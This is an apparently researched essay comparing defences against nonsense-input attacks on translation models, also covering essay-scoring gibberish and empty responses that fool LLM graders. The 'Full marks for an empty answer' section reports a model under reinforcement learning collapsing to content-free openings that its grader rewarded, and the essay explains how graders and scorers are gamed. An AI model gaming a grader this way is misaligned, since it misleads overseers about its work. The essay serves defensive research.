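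Maximising uncertainty would be awkward to apply to a translation model. Equal probabilities across all answers are a useful output from a classifier, but a translation model that assigns equal probability to thousands of tokens will still output some of them, because the search procedure always produces a translation. The defender would need an extra rule to turn low confidence into a warning or a refusal, which is close to what "learn to ignore" does.

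### Training a model to withdraw its answer

The most impressive results for this kind of repair come from Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, who trained question-answering models on texts with the evidence removed. They used the small and large versions of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Their main dataset consists of stories with questions, and annotators had marked the part of the story that supports each answer. To remove the evidence, they cut each story off after the supporting sentence, in case later text repeated the information, and then deleted that sentence.

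Most answers were phrases that the model had to copy from the story, so deleting the evidence could also delete the answer. To prevent this, the researchers put the answer back as a fragment. For example, "Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work" became "Alan works in an office. park." A faithful model should now answer "unknown" when asked where Alan goes after work. Depending on the model, 44% to 58% of answers still matched the original exactly, compared with 67% to 79% when the supporting sentence was there.

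Those figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a stranded word like "park" is an obvious thing to copy. Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues made the test fairer by having GPT-3.5 write a natural sentence containing the answer word. The large RoBERTa model then gave the original answer 32% of the time, down from 56%. On a second dataset, built from Wikipedia paragraphs, its rate fell from 70% to 18%. Even so, a model that gives the old answer to a third of unanswerable questions is not following the text closely.

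Their remedy, intervention-based training, trains the model on both the intact and edited stories. The model learns to give the correct answer when the evidence is there and "unknown" when it is missing. The table shows how often the large models gave the original correct answer before and after this change in training. A high figure is good in the full-story column and bad in the other two.

| Model | Full story | Evidence deleted, answer left as a fragment | Evidence deleted, answer in a new sentence |
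|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.1% → 69.8% | 57.8% → 5.1% | 46.3% → 32.9% |
| RoBERTa | 77.7% → 76.9% | 55.7% → 5.0% | 32.0% → 5.7% |
| XLNet | 78.9% → 75.8% | 44.3% → 5.5% | 42.4% → 19.5% |

In the middle column, the problem looks almost completely fixed for all three models, but only RoBERTa kept the gain when the answer came in a natural sentence. BERT seems to have learned partly to spot the stranded fragment, a by-product of the editing that has little to do with meaning. A translation model could likewise learn to recognise peculiarities shared by its noisy training sentences. But on the Wikipedia dataset, every model kept nearly all of its improvement on the natural sentences, so the shortcut isn't inevitable.

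The training also made some models worse on intact stories. XLNet's accuracy fell by about three points, and it answered "unknown" to 5.1% of questions about full stories, up from 0.9%, although fewer than 1% of those questions had no answer. On stories that ended with the supporting sentence, its rate of "unknown" answers rose from 2.6% to 10.7%. RoBERTa's rates rose much less, to 2.7% and 4.0% respectively. The small versions of BERT and RoBERTa became slightly more accurate on full stories.

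Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues then compared the models' internal summary of each full story with their summary of the same story after an edit. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Before the new training, deleting the evidence barely changed the large RoBERTa model's summary, with an average similarity of 0.88. After the training, the similarity fell to 0.47. Cutting off the text after the evidence had little effect before the training (0.97) or after it (0.95). They take this as a sign that the model now ties its summary of a story to the relevant evidence. The results fit that explanation, but a model that had learned a separate signal for missing evidence could show the same pattern.

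These results have a more basic limitation as support for "learn to deal" in translation. The correct answer for every edited story was "unknown", so the model had a definite target and did not have to work out a new output from a penalty on the old one. In that respect the method is closer to "learn to ignore", which also supplies one fixed reply, although "unknown" is a true answer to the question and doesn't reject the story. The experiment shows that a model can learn to withdraw an unsupported answer when training gives it a replacement.

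### When the edit reverses the answer

If the training had repaired the models' understanding in general, they should also have improved at noticing edits that reverse an answer. Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues tested this with 275 yes-or-no questions about stories they had edited to reverse the correct answer. In one story, someone had apparently kicked in the door of a house, and the question was whether there had been a break-in. In the edited version, the door was open and the victims might have invited the killers in.

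With ordinary training, the large RoBERTa model's accuracy fell from 94.2% on the original stories to 72.7% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right for 67.3% of questions. Intervention-based training made no significant difference. The models had learned to respond to missing evidence, but this did not help them when the evidence supported the opposite answer.

Most of the edits that fooled the models were subtle. RoBERTa failed to switch its answer on 73 questions it had originally got right, and only 6 of those were edited by simply adding or removing a "no" or "not". The Wikipedia questions, which mostly asked whether two things had something in common, were harder. After edits such as changing "American" to "Australian", the large BERT model's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 39.0%, and it got both versions right only 10.1% of the time. These figures imply that it got at least one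 version of every question right. Since the correct answer always flipped, it must have given the same answer to both versions about 90% of the time.

Larger models of the period did no better. Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without special training, and it fell from 94.2% to 61.5% on the edited stories. It also kept the original answer in 28% of cases after the researchers deleted the evidence and left the answer as a fragment. These results are from 2022 and are a poor guide to how often current systems make the same mistakes. They are more useful as evidence about training, because they show that a model can improve greatly on one kind of altered meaning and not at all on another.

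### Adding harmless changes to the training

A defender can guard against over-sensitivity by training on harmless changes as well, as Chen, Ji and Evans did with synonyms and antonyms. Their success against both kinds of attack is evidence that a model can respond to altered meaning without becoming unstable.

A similar scheme for translation would use three versions of each sentence. The clean sentence and a paraphrase would share the gold translation, and the model would be penalised for giving that translation for the altered sentence. A model that changed its translation after every edit would do badly on the paraphrases. This should help the model learn a more sensible boundary between edits that change the meaning and edits that don't, but it still wouldn't learn how to translate the altered sentence.

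For many altered sentences, a defender can do better than a penalty. If "He is playing guitar" becomes "He is playing piano", a human translator can supply the new translation, and ordinary training then directly raises the probability of the right word. The penalty is most needed when nobody can supply a translation, which is also when its lack of guidance about what to output matters most. This may partly explain why "learn to deal" lowered the success rate of attacks on the German model only moderately, from 84.0% to 62.2%.

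## The case for learning to ignore nonsense

People who rely on a translation often can't read the original, so a fluent translation of gibberish gives them no sign that anything is wrong. "Learn to deal" doesn't solve this problem, because the jumbled English still produces a French sentence, only a different one. A human translator who received the same jumble would tell the client that it made no sense. On this view, that message is the correct output. It is the same for every jumble, so a defender can write it once and use it as the training target for nonsense, which otherwise has none.

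The goal is also more modest, because the model has to recognise nonsense but doesn't have to understand ordinary sentences any better than before. Someone could accept that translation models guess too much from a few cues and still want them to reject gibberish until researchers solve that problem. Other software can also act on the fixed reply. A moderation system that checks only translations could send every post that receives the reply to a human moderator, whereas a slightly altered translation would probably pass unnoticed.

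### Supplying the missing target

The simplest way to train this defence is to pair each noisy text x′ with the dummy sentence d, mix these pairs with the ordinary ones, and train on all of them with the usual cross-entropy loss:

−Σ log q(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, x) − Σ log q(dⱼ | d₁ … dⱼ₋₁, x′).

As before, the first sum keeps the model translating genuine sentences. The second raises the probability of each token in the dummy sentence when the input is noisy. The noisy pairs have the same form as the others, so existing training software can handle them without changes.

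The second sum guides training much more clearly than a penalty on the old translation. Suppose that on a jumbled sentence the model gives "Il" a probability of 0.9 as the first word, "On" 0.06 and "Cette" 0.001. If the dummy sentence starts with "Cette", one cross-entropy training step raises the score of "Cette" by 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. It lowers every other token's score by that token's current probability, so "Il" drops by 0.9 and "On" by 0.06. The unlikelihood penalty would also lower "Il", but it would give the largest upward push to "On", the next most likely first word.

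In the supplementary material for *Ignorance is Bliss*, the defended German model translated "I would dearly love to talk about things that have one side" correctly. When the attacker changed the sentence to "me wouldn ; England dear very speaking upon items who have a page hands", the model output "Dieser Satz ist nicht korrekt" ("This sentence is not correct"). The French model likewise output "Cette phrase n'est pas correcte" for "She will stays is extremely works various upper differential c".

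The defence does little for genuine sentences, as another German example shows. The original sentence was about people with "pimped carroças", which are decorated carts. The defended model translated the carts as a carpet, with an adjective that seems to be made up. The attacker's version of the sentence contained the word "carpet", probably because it fit this mistranslation. The model rejected the attacker's version but mistranslated the genuine sentence without warning.

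The wording of the reply matters more for readers than for training. "Cette phrase n'est pas correcte" is also a correct translation of "This sentence is not correct", so someone translating a grammar book couldn't tell a rejection from a translation. A defender could avoid this by training the model to output a special token that never appears in ordinary text and having the software display a warning in its place.

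### One network for two jobs

The defended model has no separate component for checking its input, so the encoder has to detect signs that the words don't fit together while it reads them for translation. The decoder, which writes the output, has to use those signs to choose between translating and rejecting within the first few tokens, because once it has written "Cette phrase n'est", the rest of the reply is nearly certain.

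Both jobs also share the same weights, so training on noisy text can change how the model treats genuine text. The mix of training data therefore matters. Suppose that a share π of the training inputs are noisy, and let n(x) and c(x) be how often the sentence x occurs among the noisy and the genuine inputs. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would give the dummy sentence a probability of

πn(x) / (πn(x) + (1 − π)c(x)),

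which is the chance that x is noisy, given the training mix. For a clumsy sentence that is equally common in both groups, this comes to 0.5 if half the training inputs are noisy and 0.1 if a tenth are.

Even a probability of 0.1 for the dummy sentence may be enough for a rejection, because the search procedure looks for the likeliest complete output. A genuine sentence usually has many acceptable translations, which share the remaining 0.9. Each choice of wording divides that probability further, while the dummy sentence loses almost none after its opening. If the best translation gets 5% of the 0.9, its probability is 0.045, less than half that of the dummy sentence. The model could therefore reject a sentence that is nine times likelier to be genuine than noisy. This won't always happen, because real search procedures take shortcuts and often adjust for length. A defender could also prevent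 it by calculating the dummy sentence's probability directly and rejecting only above a chosen level.

### Where the noisy text comes from

The attack is the obvious source of noisy training text, since the defended model needs to reject the attack's output. Using the 2019 search to alter every sentence in Chaturvedi and colleagues' German training set could take nearly 17 billion gradient steps, at 20 tokens per sentence. A defender would probably alter only a small part of the set.

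Replacing words at random takes almost no computation, and it may be more useful for "learn to ignore" than for "learn to deal", which needs examples that fool the model. At the start of training, the dummy sentence is improbable for every input, so any jumble produces a large loss. But the model may then learn to reject only text that looks random. An attacked sentence such as "anymore exception another stuff arrived in the similar meanwhile" keeps much of its original order and many near-synonyms, so it may look more like genuine text than a random jumble does.

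Misspelled text should stay out of the noisy group, because pairing it with the dummy sentence would teach the model to reject input from people who type badly. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break* (2017), which disrupted translation models with artificial and natural errors, notes that adversarial training is sensitive to the type of examples used. That is a reason to gather nonsense from several sources.

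### Other ways to reject an input

To teach a classifier to reject nonsense, the defender can add a label for invalid input to its usual K labels and train it on nonsense examples with that label. The network then divides its probability among K + 1 labels, which takes almost no extra computation. The dummy sentence serves the same purpose for a model that writes text. An invalid class is easier to manage because a classifier makes only one choice, and its probability for that class can be used directly as a measure of how suspicious the input is.

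Another option is to leave the model unchanged and reject any input on which its confidence is too low. For a translation of n tokens, a natural measure of confidence is the average log-probability per token, which equals −L/n, where L is the loss of the model's own translation. The defender can pick the cut-off using only genuine text.

The 2019 attack minimises this L. When the search gets the loss back to its original level, the model is at least as confident about the nonsense as about the original sentence. Any threshold that accepts the original therefore accepts the nonsense too. A threshold might work better against a brute-force attack that only checks whether the output has changed, or on a model that has already learned to be unsure about nonsense.

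The defender can also put a separate detector in front of the model. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to distinguish normal text from text that an attacker had altered. They used four attacks designed to change a classifier's answer. One altered characters, two replaced words and one rephrased whole sentences. The results were often odd enough to reveal the attack. For example, a film's "blend of comedy and romance" became "mixtures of mockery and ballad".

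They tested the detector on 500 attacked and 500 normal examples for each attack and dataset, and its accuracy ranged from 84.3% to 98.1%. But on one set of film reviews, it missed a quarter of the examples from TextFooler, an attack that swaps in synonyms. On another set of film reviews, it caught 90.2%, but its precision of 81.0% implies that it also flagged about a fifth of the normal examples.

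In Wang and colleagues' system, a false alarm of this kind does limited harm because the system still answers. It randomly alters the flagged text, for instance by replacing a quarter of its words with synonyms or translating it into another language and back, and passes the result to the classifier. A single alteration undid more than half of the attacks. This method suits attacks that rely on a precise choice of words to push the model towards the wrong answer. It is unlikely to help with an invariance-based attack, since gibberish remains gibberish after its words are replaced with synonyms. A translation system could use the same detector and give a fixed refusal instead of altering the text, but each false alarm would then leave someone without a translation.

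| Method | What it needs in training | What it needs at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy sentence | Noisy texts paired with the fixed reply, mixed with ordinary pairs | Nothing more than ordinary translation |
| Invalid class | Noisy texts labelled as invalid | One more possible label |
| Confidence threshold | No retraining, but genuine text to set the cut-off | A comparison of the model's confidence with the cut-off |
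| Separate detector | Noisy and genuine texts for the detector only | A second network that reads every input |

A separate detector can't make the translations worse, because the translation model doesn't change. The detector's owner can also adjust or replace it without retraining the main model. The detector does require additional computation, although at 110 million parameters it is small compared with a current language model. The dummy sentence avoids that computation and may benefit from what the translation model has already learned about the source language. Neither approach's advantages seem decisive without a direct comparison.

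### High marks for gibberish

Developers of automated essay scoring also had to choose between repairing the model and adding a step that rejects nonsensical input. *BABEL Generator* describes a program that Perelman and three collaborators built to test these scoring systems. It takes a few keywords and produces a grammatical essay full of long, rare words that make no sense together. One essay included the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

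The team submitted essays to a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for admission to graduate school. The site scored them with e-rater, a program from Educational Testing Service (ETS) that also supplied one of the two scores on each essay in the real exam. Of 38 gibberish essays with a recorded score, 16 received the top score of 6, 18 received a 5 and 4 received a 4. Some were praised in the feedback for "a clear and insightful position".

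The scores in Perelman's list are also strongly linked to essay length. The four essays that received a 4 were the four shortest, at 481 to 536 words, and every essay that received a 6 had at least 896 words. Another essay, at 1,071 words, received a 0 and a notice that it was too long for accurate scoring. So e-rater could already reject an essay, but it didn't detect that the other 38 were meaningless.

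*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes an earlier case of this problem. In a 2001 study, experts who tried to trick e-rater found that repeating the same paragraphs over and over could raise the score. The program combined measures of features such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary in a linear formula, so an essay with the right features could score well whatever it meant.

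Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, left the scoring formula in place and added a detector. They gathered BABEL essays and good-faith essays for five writing tasks from three exams. They then trained a classifier on features that e-rater already calculated, so the detector needed little extra computation. It separated the two groups with 100% accuracy.

They then ran it on 434,656 responses from real exams. It flagged 76 of them, or about one in 5,700, and human experts had already judged all 76 unscorable or given them a score of 1. In high-stakes exams, flagged essays usually go to a human reader, so a mistaken flag is less serious there than in a translation system with no one to take over.

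The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the detector had to recognise the output of one program with a distinctive style. Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, based on how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. It only partly separated gibberish from good-faith essays, and how well it did depended on the task. They acknowledge that BABEL is just one way of gaming the system, and that students are unlikely to write anything so incoherent in an exam.

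Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist. He and his collaborators had built BABEL for research, to show that a student could raise the score of any essay by adding the features that e-rater rewards. Detecting BABEL essays doesn't fix that weakness, just as rejecting jumbled English wouldn't stop a translation model from guessing at ordinary sentences. His objection is a sound criticism of the scoring formula but a weaker one of the detector, which stopped e-rater from giving top marks to BABEL essays while affecting almost no real candidates.

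ETS later patented a classifier for nonsensical computer-generated essays, described in Cahill, Chodorow and Flor's *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2023). *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) notes that five years earlier even untrained readers could easily spot a machine-made essay. But newer language models write essays that make sense, so a test for nonsense won't catch them.

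### Full marks for an empty answer

Language models used as graders have even accepted responses with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this while training a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received each question, a reference answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response matched the reference. The training collapsed when the model began producing little more than openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the grader kept marking them as correct.

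Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general reasoning. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were openings with no answer after them, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often each grader accepted an empty response, first on average and then for the worst combination of response and question set.

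| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst when grading replies that were just a single blank space, on a set of competition mathematics problems. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates don't show how newer graders behave.

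The last two rows show the effect of training. Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that another team had trained as a grader on 160,000 marked answers. To build Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues started from the same base model and data and added 20,000 negative examples. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step answers to questions from the original data, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it "NO". Such a sentence typically only states what the solver needs to find. They then trained the model with ordinary cross-entropy on the "YES" and "NO" labels.

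Most of the improvement over the base model came from the ordinary grading data, which brought the average down from 12.6% to 1.1%. The negative examples removed most of the rest. Their effect was clearest on a set of general reasoning questions, where Multi-sub RM accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time and Master-RM-7B 0.1%. This happened even though the added examples were all sentences, with no blanks or punctuation marks among them. Normal grading hardly suffered. Agreement with human markers, where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for Master-RM-7B and 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. On two public grading tests, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on one and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on the other.

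Changes at run time were less dependable. Zhao and colleagues asked the graders to reason before deciding and took the majority verdict from five attempts. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's average error fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question and showing the grader only the response and the reference answer worked much better on mathematics. On school arithmetic, the larger model's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero. When it could see the question, it may have been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution with the reference, but this experiment can't confirm that. On general reasoning, where a grader often needs the question, the larger model's error rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

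The grader study supports the training half of the case for "learn to ignore", since it shows that a fairly small number of negative examples can stop a model from rewarding empty text. It doesn't test the use of a dummy sentence. A grader only has to choose between two words, and "NO" is already the correct label for an empty response, whereas a translation model has to learn a new kind of reply and suppress its tendency to translate whatever it receives.

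### Skipping the noise and answering anyway

The rationale models of Zhang and colleagues also learn to ignore attacks, but they try to preserve the answer. The attack adds a misleading sentence to a passage. For example, given the claim "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000", the attacker changes the names and the date and inserts "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998" into the text. This sentence resembles the claim but has no bearing on whether the claim is true, so the original label is still correct and the defender can use it for training.

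One part of the model, the extractor, produces a mask r̂ that hides some tokens, and another, the predictor, gives its answer ŷ from the rest. The two parts train together on the loss

CE(ŷ, y) + λ₁CE(r̂, r) + λ₂‖r̂‖,

where CE is cross-entropy, y is the correct answer and r is the correct mask, which keeps the original tokens and hides the attacker's. The last term favours keeping fewer tokens, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. So the training says which words to skip as well as what to answer.

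On two of the three datasets, the extractor let through between 0.2% and 6.0% of the attacker's tokens while keeping at least 95% of the others. It did worse on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where 27.8% of the attacker's tokens got past the BERT version and 16.1% got past the RoBERTa version. It still improved BERT's SQuAD score, which the attack had cut from 86.4 to 62.8. Training on attacked passages without a mask raised the score to 80.4, and the extractor raised it to 83.1. Across all the models and datasets, models with the extractor scored an average of 2.4 points higher than those only trained on attacked passages.

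The benefit depended on showing the extractor which words came from the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained it only on clean passages with the relevant words marked by people, it kept between 60% and 92% of the attacker's tokens. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* similarly reports that rationale models trained on examples of which words to select lost 4 to 10 points more under attack than those that learned to select words on their own.

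Skipping words in a jumbled sentence would be a poor substitute for rejecting it. The reader would again receive a translation with no warning, and it might well be the translation the attacker wanted to preserve.

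## The direct comparison of the two defences

In 2022 Chaturvedi and colleagues tested both defences on Transformers that translate English into German and French, and "learn to ignore" did much better. The table gives the attack success rates, with the relative reduction in brackets.

| Training | English-German | English-French |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Learn to deal | 62.2% (down 26%) | 73.8% (down 13%) |
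| Learn to ignore | 27.2% (down 68%) | 37.0% (down 56%) |

The attack still often succeeded against "learn to deal". Its success rate on German was about the same as the 61.6% that the gradient-based search of 2019 achieved on an undefended Transformer. "Learn to ignore" made a usually successful attack fail most of the time, though the attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of German sentences and more than a third of French ones.

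The two defences differ by 35.0 points for German and 36.8 for French, which is too much for the choice of test sentences to explain. All six rates are multiples of 0.2%, which fits a test of 500 sentences per language, the number used in 2019. If the test did use 500, the choice of sentences could plausibly move each rate by three or four points in either direction. Even the smallest effect in the table, the 10.8 points that "learn to deal" gained for French, is too large for sampling error to explain easily.

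It also helps to ask how much extra work each defence makes for the attacker. Suppose that every try succeeds independently with the same probability. To get back to 84.0% on the German "learn to ignore" model, the attacker would need

ln(1 − 0.840) / ln(1 − 0.272) ≈ 5.8

times as many tries. For "learn to deal" the figure is only 1.9. The French figures are 4.0 and 1.4. The true cost is probably higher for both, because some sentences may resist however long the attacker searches. But an attacker who can afford twice as much computation might undo most of what "learn to deal" achieved.

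### Did the attacker search against the defended models?

These rates mean little unless the attacker ran a new search against each defended model. Altered sentences mostly work only on the model they were made for, so almost any retraining would look like a defence against old ones. It is unclear from the abstract of *Ignorance is Bliss* whether the researchers reran the search, but the supplementary material strongly suggests that they did.

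The evidence is that the attacker's words match the defended models' mistakes. The German "learn to deal" model mistranslated "firewalls" as "Feuerwehrmänner" ("firemen"), and the attacker had replaced "walls" with "men". The same model translated "in obvious distress" as "offensichtlich unscharf" ("obviously blurred"), and the attacker's version of that sentence ends with "fuzzy". The French model turned "it clouds your thinking" into "des nuages qui pensent" ("clouds that think"), and the attacker had written "cloud who Think". These replacements make more sense if the attack was preserving these wrong translations than if it was preserving correct ones. This isn't proof, because the undefended models could have made the same mistakes, especially if the researchers built the defended models by training the undefended ones further.

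The supplement uses the label "bruteforce attack" only for its examples from undefended models. The altered sentences in its other examples look very similar to those, so the rates for the defended models are probably brute-force results too.

The failed attacks also show that the search wasn't the simplest kind of brute force. A search that kept only replacements that left the translation unchanged could never end with a different one. But the supplement shows sentences in which the attacker replaced nearly every word and ended up with a different translation. The search must therefore sometimes keep a word that changes the translation, as the 2019 attack could with its first replacement. An attacker who went back to the last version with the original translation might succeed more often than the table suggests, though with fewer words replaced.

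### Possible reasons for the gap

It is a little surprising that "learn to deal" did worse, because it trains the model to change its translation, which is exactly what the measure rewards. Several explanations are plausible, and the success rates can't distinguish between them.

The most obvious candidate explanation is that one defence gives the model a sentence to output, while the other only penalises the old translation. Suppose that training with an unlikelihood penalty has cut the probability of the old translation to 0.10, and that the best alternative now has 0.12. The model now gives a new translation, and the remaining penalty is only −log(0.90) = 0.11, so further training changes little. But the old translation is still the second most likely output, and an attacker with thousands of words to try needs only one that makes it the most likely again. If the dummy sentence had a probability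 of 0.12, its loss would be −log(0.12) = 2.12, and training would keep raising its probability until it was far more likely than any alternative. This explanation assumes that the 2022 loss resembles the unlikelihood penalty.

The defences may also differ in how much the model has to learn. Under "learn to ignore", the model is trained to give the same reply to every jumbled sentence. Under "learn to deal", it is trained to avoid a different translation for each one. Learning to avoid "Il y a de nombreux problèmes" for one jumbled sentence helps very little with another about shrimp. To do well on new sentences, the model would have to use more of the words in every source sentence, which is much harder than noticing that the words don't fit together.

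Under "learn to ignore", each strange word adds to the evidence that the sentence is nonsense, so the attacker's tenth replacement may be much harder to get past the model than the first. A model that has learned to deal with nonsensical input has no single reply that becomes more likely as strange words accumulate.

The result could also depend on tuning. "Learn to deal" needs a penalty strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that the model becomes unstable, and a poorly chosen one would make the whole approach look weak. The dummy sentence needs less tuning, although the share of noisy text in the training data still matters.

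An experiment could test the first two explanations against each other. The defender could pair each noisy sentence with its word-for-word dictionary translation. The model would then have a definite target, but a different one for every sentence. If the success rate of attacks on this model fell close to the rate for "learn to ignore", the lack of a target would be the main problem with "learn to deal". If the rate stayed high, the advantage of "learn to ignore" would seem to come from having a single reply.

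### What an exact match counts as a defence

The attack fails if the new translation differs from the original at all, so a trivial difference counts as a successful defence. The supplement gives six such successes for "learn to deal". In the table below, the middle column shows the number of source tokens the attacker replaced, including punctuation marks. The last column shows how many words of the original translation reappear in the same order in the new one.

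| Subject of the sentence | Source tokens replaced | Translated words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the corner (German) | 26 of 26 | 16 of 20 |
| Going up three floors (French) | 12 of 14 | 8 of 10 |
| Running firewalls (German) | 12 of 14 | 9 of 12 |
| Releasing cortisol (French) | 21 of 25 | 11 of 20 |
| Finishing in the seventh century (French) | 2 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Eco-friendly shrimp (German) | 2 of 7 | 2 of 4 |

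The sentence about the corner is the worst case. The attacker replaced every token, producing a string that begins "coming Make high ; gone shall During corners". The model changed "Ecke" ("corner") to "Ecken" ("corners") and shortened "und es liegt unten" ("and it lies below") to "plus unten" ("plus below"). The rest of the German stayed the same, so it is hard to see this as a model that has learned to deal with altered meaning.

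The firewall sentence is not much better. The new translation does mention "antike Viren", which reflects the attacker's "ancient viruses". But it also replaces "Feuerwehrmänner" with "Feuerwehrleute", a gender-neutral word for the same people, and that change alone would have counted as a success.

"Learn to deal" sometimes worked as intended. In the cortisol sentence, the attacker's "Cities" and "continuity" appear in the French as "villes" and "continuité", and the result is so garbled that a French reader would know something was wrong. In the seventh-century sentence, the attacker replaced "the" with "hands" and the "A" of "A.D." with "Agnes". The new French says that someone called Agnes completed the work, which is a fair attempt at translating a strange input. However, the model also changed "fut finalement terminé" to "a finalement été achevé", which means the same thing, although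 the attacker hadn't changed "was finally completed". This is a mild form of over-sensitivity, which the measure rewards.

A less strict definition of attack success would change these results. If an attack succeeded whenever the new translation was within five tokens of the old one, four of the six examples would count as successes, counting words and punctuation marks as the supplement prints them. That margin is too generous for one of the four, the shrimp sentence, because its translation has only five tokens. The other three are fairly clear cases of a translation that barely changed.

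The same change would hardly affect "learn to ignore", because "Dieser Satz ist nicht korrekt" has almost nothing in common with a normal translation. So exact matching probably makes the gap between the two defences look smaller than it is. Reporting the average BLEU score between the old and new translations, a component of the 2019 composite score e(M), would show how much each defended model's output changed.

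Exact matching is also easy to cheat. If a program printed the English source underneath every translation, any change to the input would change the output, so the attack success rate would fall to zero even though the translations themselves were no better.

### A low success rate without better understanding

"Learn to ignore" can also score well without improving the model's grasp of ordinary sentences. Once the model recognises a jumble, its fixed reply is guaranteed to differ from its output for the original sentence, however it handles ordinary language. Jacobsen and colleagues tried to fix excessive invariance in image classifiers by changing the training objective so that the classifier would use everything relevant to its decision. "Learn to ignore" instead adds training examples, which a model can fit by learning a few signs of nonsense.

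The supplement contains some evidence that the original weakness survives. The defended German model translated "it would start to climb up the wall in jerky fashion" but left out "in jerky fashion". The defended French model translated "It will remain in very fundamental respects very different" as "Elle restera très différentes", which omits "in very fundamental respects" and is ungrammatical. Both models would probably give the same translation if someone deleted the missing phrase from the English, which is excessive invariance in ordinary text. An attack that produces only jumbles won't measure this.

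The measure does catch one kind of bad model. A model that gave the dummy sentence for every input, clean or noisy, would always repeat its original output, so the attack success rate would be 100%. If a model rejects a clean sentence, the attacker only has to find a jumble that it also rejects, which should be easy, so nearly every such sentence would count as a success for the attacker. Unless the researchers left these sentences out, the defended models therefore can't have rejected much more than 27.2% of the clean German test sentences or 37.0% of the French ones. These limits are far too high to be reassuring, because a translation service that refused even 5% of normal sentences would annoy a lot of people.

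### What a fair verdict needs

The abstract gives only attack success rates, and the supplement gives translations without scores. To choose between the defences, a user would also need to know how each one affects normal translation. Both change the weights of the whole network, so either could make normal translation worse.

The examples give some reason to worry that the defences harm the translation of clean text. The undefended models clearly mistranslate one of their six clean sentences, in which "to tempt us" becomes "to allow us". The "learn to deal" models clearly mistranslate four of six, and the "learn to ignore" models mistranslate or leave something out of four of six. But the researchers chose these sentences to illustrate attacks, and the three groups contain different sentences, some much harder than others. BLEU scores for all three kinds of model on the same clean test set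 would be much better evidence.

BLEU alone would not be enough to evaluate "learn to ignore". If the model rejected 2% of genuine sentences, a score of about 29 would fall by roughly 0.6, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs. The evaluation therefore needs to report separately how many clean sentences receive the dummy reply.

The number of words replaced under each defence also matters. In all six "learn to ignore" examples the attacker changed most of the sentence, but those attacks failed. The 27.2% of attacks that succeeded on the German model may have changed just as much, or many of them may have changed only a word or two. If the attacker only swapped in a synonym, the model would be wrong to reject the sentence. The ideal attack success rate may therefore not be zero, and readers can't judge how serious the remaining successes are without knowing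 how much of each sentence the attacker left unchanged.

A fair test would also include noise that the defenders didn't train on, and sentences that an editor has changed into other sensible sentences. "Learn to deal" might do relatively well on the edited sentences, since it at least encourages the model to detect changes, whereas there is no particular reason to expect learning to reject jumbles to help. The 2022 rates can't show this because they come from an attack that mostly produces nonsense.

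Repeated training runs would show how stable the results are. Two models with the same design and data can behave differently because they start from different random weights, and the abstract gives one rate for each combination of language and defence. It is somewhat reassuring that "learn to ignore" outperformed "learn to deal" by a similar margin in German and French. The size of the effect of "learn to deal" is less certain, since it was twice as large for German as for French.

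Other work on translation defences has reported drawbacks more openly. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), which cites the 2019 attack, proposes a defence against people who copy a translation system by collecting its outputs. According to its abstract, the defence somewhat reduces the system's BLEU score and speed.

No published replication of the 2022 comparison appears to exist as of October 2026. Chaturvedi's thesis covers several defences against the attack, but it comes from the same line of research, so it isn't an independent check. Utpal Garain, who co-authored both the attack and the defences, has a page at the Indian Statistical Institute that links to the paper and its supplement but not to code for the defences. Anyone repeating the comparison may therefore have to rebuild the attack and both training methods, and small choices in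 the search could change the success rates. The models should not be an obstacle if they are about as small as those of 2019.

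## Whether nonsensical input has a right output

The comparison counts it as a failure whenever the translation stays the same after the input is altered. That is fair only if the altered sentence no longer means what the original meant. If a reader could still work out the original, keeping the translation may be the most helpful response, but both defences train the model not to keep it.

Chaturvedi and colleagues object because they expect users to lose trust in a system that gives completely different sentences the same translation. They compare this to He and Glass's standard for chatbots, which should never produce an egregious reply, whether or not the input makes sense. The comparison doesn't quite work, because an insult is a bad reply to almost any message, while the quality of "Il y a de nombreux problèmes" as a translation depends on the source sentence.

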